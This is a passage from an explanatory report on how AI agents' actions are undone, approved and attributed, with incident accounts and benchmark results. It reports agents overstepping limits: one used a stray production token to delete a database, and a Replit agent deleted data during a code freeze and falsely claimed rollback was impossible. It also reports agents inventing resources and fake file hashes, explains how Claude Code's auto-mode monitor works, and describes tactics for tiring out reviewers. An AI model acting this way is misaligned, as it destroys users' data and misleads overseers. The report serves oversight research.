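| Ship the goods | Recall the parcel or arrange a return | Compensable if the goods come back or the customer pays for them; otherwise irreversible | Postage and delay |

If the warehouse has no stock, shipping fails and the first three steps need compensation. Working backwards makes sense because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent deleted the order first, it might also delete the record of which card to refund and how much. However, it is safer to depart from strict reverse order by refunding the card before sending the correction email, and then cancelling the order. If the email went first and the refund failed, the shop would have told the customer something false for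 a second time. If a parcel is already on its way, stopping it comes first, because that gets harder by the hour while a refund can wait a few hours.

Which kind a step is also depends on its place in the chain. The order record is restorable until the email goes out. After that, the customer knows about the order even if the record is deleted. The shop could avoid most of this work by having the agent check the stock before charging the card and send the confirmation only when the warehouse has the goods ready.

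Some researchers have applied sagas to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing agents from taking actions that are hard to reverse, a system called SagaLLM writes compensating actions while it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a list of the actions taken and has a separate undo agent reverse them. Compensating actions written by a language model can also contain mistakes, so a shop might prefer to have engineers write the refund procedure once and let the agent call it.

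### Tests of undo for AI agents

Few researchers have worked on undo for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and a way to undo effects on outside systems in even fewer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the later text, while changes to the outside world may be permanent. Rewinding Cursor's conversation to the start of the staging task would not have restored any of PocketOS's reservations. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the context and the agent's working environment, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. This helps with files in the environment but not with data on another company's servers.

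*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that can complete a task can also recover from a fault partway through. It ran each of 12 business tasks, such as a subscription renewal or a wire transfer, in paired trials that were identical except for a fault in one. In the main experiment, the outside system made the requested change but its confirmation never reached the agent. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the fault-free trials. With the fault, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. When the software simply retried the request, 53% of trials ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge.

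Larger commercial models did worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of the trials that had no fault. With simple retries, they recovered in 78% of cases where the fault came before the outside system had changed anything, but in only 21% of cases where the confirmation went missing. The main difficulty is therefore not knowing whether the change has happened. The same problem affects the shop's saga. If the confirmation of a card payment is missing, the agent should neither charge again nor refund until it has checked with the payment company.

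Sah and colleagues then kept the same models but changed the servers so that all 12 tasks ran on systems that recognise and ignore repeated requests. Recovery rose to 97%, from 33% when only some of the servers could do this, and the duplicates disappeared. As with Railway's two ways of deleting a volume, the outcome depended far more on the system receiving the command than on the agent sending it. This remedy does not help when a fault interrupts a change halfway. On the four tasks that allowed such a fault, neither retrying nor making requests safe to repeat recovered any cases. An agent that checked the state first recovered 26%, all of them in one task. The benchmark did not test compensating transactions, and 12 tasks are too few to predict recovery rates in other businesses.

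Even a successful restore can cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi restored the saved copy of a whole file after an agent's edit to one paragraph and a later edit to another. This erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later one, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. In git, the documented command for undoing the agent's last commit (a saved set of changes) instead removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

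PocketOS faced a version of this problem because its customers had been entering data into the three-month-old copy since the deletion. Replacing that copy with the recovered database could have erased their new bookings. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how they combined the two databases.

Waghmare and Sufi's tests are small and use artificial files, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. They also show how hard it is to label an action in advance. Text typed into a simple form survived closing and reopening a browser tab in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so whether "close tab" is reversible can depend on the browser. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 agent tools, of which 203 change something, and marked 115 of those 203 as irreversible. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated most of the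 others as harder to undo. A firm that lets agents freely use any tool marked "reversible" is relying on judgements as uncertain as these.

### Other deletions, and what they cannot show about frequency

In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent's output stated that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, so a user who had believed the agent would have lost recoverable data.

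In September 2026 TechRadar reported that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, states this as fact, while the site's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* also has a headline with the word "allegedly". The reported rate is roughly 470 files a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to have saved many of them.

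A Swedish case from October 2026 may not have involved an agent. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that a production company had let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted a fully edited season of a reality show. Five days after the first story, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 has an interest in how its production looks, but its investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere was moved to 2027.

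Such stories cannot show how often agents delete things they should not, because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without incident. Ten known deletions in a year would be one in a thousand if agents had done 10,000 tasks on production systems, and one in ten million if they had done 100 million. Crane lists several earlier failures of Cursor and writes that "the pattern is clear", but a list of failures looks much the same at either rate. There is no matching count for human developers either, so the stories cannot show whether agents are worse.

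The collections also cover incidents unevenly. A deletion that someone reverses from a dashboard five minutes later rarely makes the news, so the collections probably overstate the share of agent mistakes that cause lasting harm. Firms also have reasons not to disclose losses, though, which works in the other direction. Entries can also go out of date. The OECD's summary still reports significant data loss at PocketOS and doesn't mention the recovery.

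### The objection that this was ordinary bad access control

Many readers thought the agent was not the main problem. A commenter at Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent run volumeDelete. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user replied that customers would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The Freedom of the Press Foundation blamed the loss partly on the decision to give an agent access to production.

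Much of this is right. A faulty script with the same token could have sent the same request, and a customer had lost production data through the same command eleven days earlier. The remedies are also old: narrower tokens, no passwords in stray files, and a backup with a different provider. PocketOS could have kept such a backup regardless of how Railway's API worked.

But by Crane's account, nobody decided to give the agent access to production. PocketOS gave it a task in staging, and it found a token in an unrelated file that let it into production. A forgotten token is a modest risk when only colleagues can read it, because a developer who hits a login problem in staging is unlikely to search for another password and use it to delete a disk. An agent that tries one route after another may do so within seconds. In practice, an agent's authority includes everything it can reach, whatever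 its principal meant to delegate. Limiting an agent to the authority its task needs therefore means controlling what it can find in the machine's files, as well as the permissions people deliberately grant.

Access control also cannot prevent a mistaken deletion when deleting is part of the agent's job, because even the narrowest token that lets an agent delete unused volumes lets it delete the wrong one. To recover, the firm needs either a delay before the deletion becomes permanent, long enough for somebody to notice the mistake, or a copy that the agent's token cannot reach.

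## Approving an agent's commands: what human reviewers catch

Railway deleted PocketOS's database without asking anyone to confirm the command. An obvious remedy is an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or an automated check allows it. Anthropic's Claude Code used to have a human gate by default. Before it changed a file or ran a command, it showed the user the action and waited for a yes or no. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default on several plans with an automated check called auto mode. It also published a study in which the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

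### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

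The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
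| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review whatever auto mode allows would have raised the number of blocked commands in this study from 937 to 943, increasing the share blocked by about half a percentage point. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Some of that decline may reflect which testers got that far, since those who approve everything immediately reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Tiredness also cannot be the main explanation for the misses, because testers approved about five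 out of six dangerous commands even at the start.

### What the test can show about real reviewers

With more than a thousand testers, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how far the result applies to people doing their own work. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the project, and they did not know the code as well as its owner would, which would both make them less likely to object. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, and every session contained a dangerous command. A developer who sees one in several thousand prompts may be more likely to miss it.

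The commands were also "clearly dangerous", the kind auto mode was built to recognise. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work longer without interruption. The study is good evidence that people who approve a stream of commands while trying to do something else will miss even obvious dangers. It does not show that an engineer who gets a single request to delete the company's own database would approve it 86% of the time.

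Figures from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That does not by itself prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those users probably just wanted something done differently, so the figure does not measure how well they spot danger, but it suggests that they read the plans. Users have also been removing permission prompts themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

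Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. However, users chose their own mode, and if developers who work on production databases prefer manual approval, their sessions would contain more production damage even if both modes were equally good at stopping harmful actions.

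### What the automated check sees

In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so an attacker cannot instruct it directly by hiding text in them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it also does not receive the agent's own explanations, because the agent might use them to talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed.

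The check first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons longer about anything it flagged. Most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, skip it. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data outside. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for another token, much as PocketOS's agent did in a different coding tool.

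When the check blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of the task. A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", which the check will treat as a reason to block. But the software shortens long conversations, which can remove the message that set the limit. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

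### Why the same check misses 11% or 81%

Published miss rates for auto mode vary enormously, mostly because the tests used different kinds of dangerous action.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | As above |
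| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions beyond the intended scope of 128 ambiguous requests | 81.0% overall; 70.3% of those the check reviewed | 31.9% of those the check reviewed |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 prompts with a clearly dangerous command | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 actions from a rerun of the 128 requests | 54% | 37% |

The March figures are out of date because Anthropic has since changed both the check and the model behind it. The 17% was also imprecise, since it represents about nine misses in 52 actions. The reason for the misses is still useful to know. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the code's shared history.

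The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. The agent made 253 changes, 93 of which were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode does not review. When the agent could not delete something with a command, it sometimes got the same result by editing the file that recorded it. With those edits included, auto mode missed 81.0% of the changes that went too far. Among the 160 changes it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction".

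Later work supports that explanation. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and two other products, Codex and Qwen Code. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

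Yang and colleagues then added the missing limit to each request and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's check missed 8% of the actions it should have blocked, down from 67%, and wrongly blocked 2% of permitted actions, down from 42%. Without the added sentence, stronger models did not consistently help. The 67% and the 54% in the table come from the same 24 actions. The check judged them differently on different occasions, so the apparent improvement since April may be noise.

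Auto mode therefore recognises obviously dangerous commands well but is poor at guessing limits that nobody stated. Ji and colleagues did not give their ambiguous cases to human reviewers, so nobody knows whether people would do better. A hired tester would have lacked the same information as auto mode. The person who made the request, however, might know that half of the affected files belong to a colleague, and such knowledge is the best argument for keeping human approval.

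### Why people approve too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and real products may be wrong less often, so the size of the effect in a clinic is uncertain. But the radiologists were in a similar position to a reviewer who has approved many harmless commands and then gets a bad one.

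Decision fatigue is a decline in judgement after making many decisions. It is easy to confuse with habituation, in which people stop paying attention to something because it has always been harmless. A break cures fatigue but may not restore attention to a prompt that someone has learned to ignore. Either could explain the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study.

The best field evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between their earliest and latest reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the reviewers who became more approving cut their comments most. Over the same months, approval of human programmers'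 code in those projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

The agents may have improved, which would make approving more of their code sensible. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly. They think habituation is a better explanation because people also inspected less, but a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might also inspect less. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the code waited longer in a queue.

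Evidence for loss of skill is thinner. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people in practice but leaves them the rare, difficult cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents has the same effect. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity during essay writing in people who used a language model, but that is only distantly related to the ability to judge a database command. Loss of skill also cannot explain Anthropic's result, because people don't lose a skill in one session.

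Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns something to read, while an agent's user has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise the steps. In Yu and colleagues' data, which cover about seven months, more experience was associated with less inspection. People may still adapt over a longer period, but a firm that deploys agents now cannot rely on that.

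### One reviewer and twenty agents

Oversight saturation occurs when agents produce more actions than their reviewers, however careful, can meaningfully examine. For example, if 20 agents each sent 30 requests an hour to one reviewer, who needed two minutes for each, every hour of requests would take 20 hours to review.

requests per hour = 20 × 30 = 600

reviews per hour = 60 ÷ 2 = 30

growth of the queue = 600 − 30 = 570 per hour

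After an eight-hour day, 4,560 requests are waiting, enough to occupy the reviewer for another 19 working days. To keep up, the reviewer would have to decide on a request every 6 seconds (3,600 ÷ 600), or the firm could employ 20 reviewers working without breaks.

The queue grows like this only if the agents keep working while they wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue never exceeds 20 requests, but each agent gets one answer every 40 minutes and runs at a twentieth of its intended pace. Either way, the reviewer is under pressure to spend six seconds on a decision that needs two minutes. At that speed, the reviewer takes five minutes to reach the fiftieth prompt, the point at which Anthropic's testers were catching about 5%.

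A reviewer who gives in to this pressure leaves no queue, so the problem is no longer visible. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be saturated long before any failure reveals it. They recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long each decision takes and how often reviewers overrule the agent. When requests exceed the maximum, the firm should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

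Sending a reviewer more requests can reduce safety. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when software passed on only the riskiest 64% of actions and allowed the rest. Turan acknowledges that this benefit comes directly from the assumed decline. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, and filtering would help less with a reviewer who misses most dangers from the start.

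An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, hiding it among 50 harmless actions got it approved 40% of the time if the software sent most of the harmless ones to the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to try to wear out reviewers in this way or show them harmless-looking summaries.

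### What a gate is worth

A gate is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs:

value per action = p × c × L − D

Here p is the probability that an action is harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the gate catches, L is the loss from one harmful action and D is the cost of delay. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $20,000, so the expected loss per action is $20. A two-minute review by someone who costs $60 an hour costs $2, and an automated check costs five cents. These amounts are all hypothetical, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's study.

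| Gate | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of delay | Value per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | $3.40 | $2.00 | $1.40 |
| Person, average | 13.6% | $2.72 | $2.00 | $0.72 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | $1.00 | $2.00 | −$1.00 |
| Automated check | 89% | $17.80 | $0.05 | $17.75 |

On average, the human gate saves only slightly more than it costs, and it loses money late in the session. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, it would lose money from the start, while the automated check would still be worth about $1.73 an action.

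These figures may understate what human reviewers catch. Anthropic does not report how long its testers spent on each prompt, and someone who took two minutes might catch much more than 13.6%. The formula also needs to count the harmless actions that a check blocks, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every harmful one. The loss from blocking harmless actions belongs in D. It is small if the check blocks 0.4% of them, as in Anthropic's March test, and large if it blocks about a third, as on the ambiguous requests.

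The same calculation can show when to add a person to the automated check. In the study, people caught 6 more commands out of 1,053. With the hypothetical numbers above, adding human review prevents about 11 cents of loss per action and costs $2. It is worthwhile only when a harmful action would cost more than about $350,000. This is consistent with Anthropic's advice when it announced the new default, which was that users should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

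### Better uses of a reviewer's time

A firm that must keep a person involved, because the law requires it or the stakes are high, can still choose what that person reviews. The simplest change is to require approval only for irreversible actions. The reviewer with 20 agents can properly examine 30 of the 600 hourly requests, so at most 5% can go to a person. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for a version of this in which only uncertain or higher-impact actions reach a reviewer. In Claude Code, a firm can require a person's approval for named commands and leave the rest to auto mode.

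This depends on sorting the actions correctly, because a mislabelled irreversible action never reaches the reviewer. Waghmare and Sufi had trouble labelling agent tools, which shows how uncertain such judgements are. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately on which of the 125 actions were dangerous. Fewer prompts are also not enough on their own, since Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands early in a session. The reviewer needs to know what the command will affect and have enough time to check.

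Reviewing an agent's plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem to take seriously, but the agent can depart from the plan. A plan to fix a login problem in PocketOS's staging environment would have looked harmless and would not have included the deletion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

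Plan review works better if the reviewer also writes down what the agent is allowed to act on. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the permitted targets stated, none of the three agents attempted an action outside them. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. The researchers took these limits from the answer key, so they were complete, and a busy manager's list would not always be. Even so, taking a minute to write "only my own files, only in the test environment" probably does more good than using that minute to review ten approval prompts.

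Some designs let the reviewer or the check decide after a command has run. In the experiments in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests approval systems for coding agents, if the approver blocks a command, the software rolls it back and tells the agent why. Rollback cannot retrieve a payment or an email that has already been sent.

Agents lose less time waiting for approval if they pause only the work that depends on the answer. An agent preparing a product launch could wait for permission to email customers while it continues to write the web pages. This doesn't improve the catch rate, and if the reviewer refuses, the agent may have to redo some of that work. The queue can also grow, because the agent keeps producing requests. Slowing the agents would limit the queue, but one reviewer spending two minutes on each request could keep up with the 20 agents only if each sent no more than 1.5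 requests an hour. A firm would probably accept that limit only for work where nearly every action is dangerous.

Whichever of these a firm chooses, it needs to know what share of errors its own reviewers catch. It can measure this by planting errors, as Anthropic did. The reviewer sees a dangerous request that cannot run, and the firm records the decision. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what they catch when they have enough time, which would show how much the workload contributes to missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a reviewer who misses an error should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use it to judge performance.

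A small test can mislead because it measures a reviewer's catch rate imprecisely. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Pooling several reviewers' results narrows this range but makes the test less useful for assessing any one of them. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the planted ones and go on approving everything else.

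## A contact list that did not exist: finding which agent caused a failure

The approval studies tested one agent at a time, so nobody had to ask which agent had sent a dangerous command. When several agents share a task, a firm may know what went wrong but not which agent caused it. A harmless case from 2025 illustrates this well because the organisers ran it in public and wrote about it afterwards.

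### Four agents and an empty file

AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies pursue long tasks with little supervision. Each agent has its own computer, email account and memory, and all the agents share a group chat. In May and June 2025, four agents were trying to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents worked for two hours a day, and visitors could join the chat.

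According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people for no apparent reason and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet instead created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. All four agents, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though visitors repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents themselves and the help desk.

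Reid and colleagues, who retell the case, write that every agent that came across the file treated its existence as proof that the list was real. The agents had also saved the claim in their memories. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that after an agent has summarised its memory enough times, only the conclusion survives. An agent could then read that there was a list and find no trace of where the claim came from. According to AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 also gave false evidence, reporting SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that were not there.

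Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents ran for two hours a day, so they lost more than four days of work. The event still took place in a San Francisco park on June 18, with 23 guests.

### Each agent's part in the search

The obvious culprit is o3, since nobody would have looked for the list if o3 had not invented it. Tekofsky also reports that o3 habitually generated plausible placeholder data when it could not find the real thing, then lost track of the fact that it was fake. The organisers eventually removed o3 from the Village.

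But an invented list in a chat message would have done little harm if the next agent had replied that it didn't exist. Sonnet was in the best position to say so, because o3 had asked it to look. Instead, it created the file, so other agents could find a file as well as the claim. The file was empty, which should have made them suspicious, but they assumed its contents had gone missing.

Opus and Gemini accepted the invented list and the file, though they had created neither. Opus also produced a substitute list that made the original seem more real. The organisers contributed too, because they had built a system in which agents wrote their own memories and shared files without recording sources, and they could have intervened on the first day.

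Researchers who study such failures use definitions that would blame different agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error. They write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. A mistake is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. If the wasted four days are the failure, this rule points to o3. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes an exception when a later agent was explicitly assigned to catch the mistake. The blame then moves to the missed check, which would arguably be Sonnet's. A firm that wants to prevent a repeat needs to know both where the error came from and which safeguard failed.

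The organisers' accounts differ on when the error began. The blog post introduces the list after the agents had chosen a park, while the timeline shows them already searching for it on Day 63, a week before they chose the park. A language model wrote the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning about possible mistakes.

The case is also weak evidence of how often such failures happen. Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, meaning they show only that a behavior can occur, because the Village ran one copy of each model with one set of memories. By the end of 2025, the newer GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources.

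### Which agent, and on whose authority

Reid and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the question "who did this?" Causal attribution means identifying which agent caused an outcome, and principal attribution means identifying who authorised that agent to act. Principal attribution was easy in the AI Village because the organisers had set up all the agents and had let them choose this goal.

In a firm, principal attribution can fail even when everyone knows which agent acted. Several people may share the account the agent uses, or the agent may serve many people without recording whom each task was for. The firm's identity system may also fail to link the agent to any accountable person. If the accounts and purchasing departments both pay suppliers through one agent with one bank login, the bank's records show that the agent paid but not which department asked. Reid and colleagues think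 existing identity standards can fix these gaps.

They give three reasons why causal attribution fails. The record may be incomplete, for example if it contains each agent's replies but not the instructions it received. It may be complete but too long and tangled for anyone to identify the decisive step. Finally, there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

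Suppose a company needs 40 laptops. Three departments each have a purchasing agent, all three agents read the same stock report, and each orders 40, so the company receives 120. Correcting any one of the orders would still leave the company with 80, twice as many as it needs, so none of the three agents is decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Reid and colleagues conclude that such an outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group.

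In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed, and whether they had acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the common answers that the person at the top is responsible for everything and that the group is responsible as a whole.

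Only the first half of that test works for agents. The company can use a log to see what each purchasing agent contributed, but it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to act knowingly and freely. The full test does work for the people who set the agents up. Somebody installed three purchasing agents that could not see each other's orders, and the company can ask whether that person knew this and could have changed it.

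### Teaching software to find the culprit

If a record is complete but long, an obvious idea is to have a language model read it. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test this systematically. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer research questions, and named the collection Who&When. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

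The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly deciding which half of the record contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for finding the agent, with 53.5% correct, compared with about 21% for random guesses. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but at 14.2% correct it was hardly better than random guesses, which would have scored about 12%. In the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell to near zero.

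The agent that caused a failure is easier to identify than the step, partly because a run has fewer agents than steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may speak many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step.

Results had improved a great deal by October 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected, before choosing the decisive step. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent left the film *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison, and at step 19 the system wrongly answered five films instead of six. The method correctly blamed step 16, because the table had contained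 the film.

On the 184 runs from 2025, this method found the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. Much of this accuracy comes from the method itself, since the best of the three approaches from 2025 found the step in only 31.5% of cases with the same newer model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best step accuracy on these runs, but Deng and colleagues did not include its method in their comparison, so it is unclear which is better.

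An investigator may need only the approximate step. DeFA came within three steps of the error in 71.7% of cases, slightly more than the 68.5% for reading the whole record at once. But many of these runs have ten steps or fewer, so "within three steps" can cover most of the run.

### Why the highest scores are the least convincing

Deng and colleagues did even better on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer and much larger collection, finding the exact step 80.3% of the time. According to *ReCast* (2026), the builders of Who&When Pro made each of its 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This gives much firmer labels than an expert's judgement, because the builders know what they changed.

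It also seems to make the errors easier to spot. The same model, reading the whole record at once, found the step in 69.7% of these runs, compared with 17.9% of the original 184. Xu and Gao (2026) found one possible reason in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. Their simple word-counting program looked at each step separately, so it could not check a step against the rest of the run. In the two agent systems that record their reasoning, the program still found 95% to 100% of the inserted errors from the reasoning text alone. In one of those systems, the reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs.

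Models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. Untrained models lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses untrained models, so it probably does not depend on this clue. Inserted errors may still be easier to spot than the ones agents make themselves. On a different benchmark, a similar word-counting program found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones.

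Real failures also tend to be longer. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, in which the original error came a median of 48 steps before the end. In more than a quarter of the runs, over 100 steps followed the error.

### What missing records cost

The records of the 184 runs from 2025 contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. They therefore collected 220 new failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and the system's design, and tested how much worse a judge did when they removed parts of those records.

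| Study | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 184, outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
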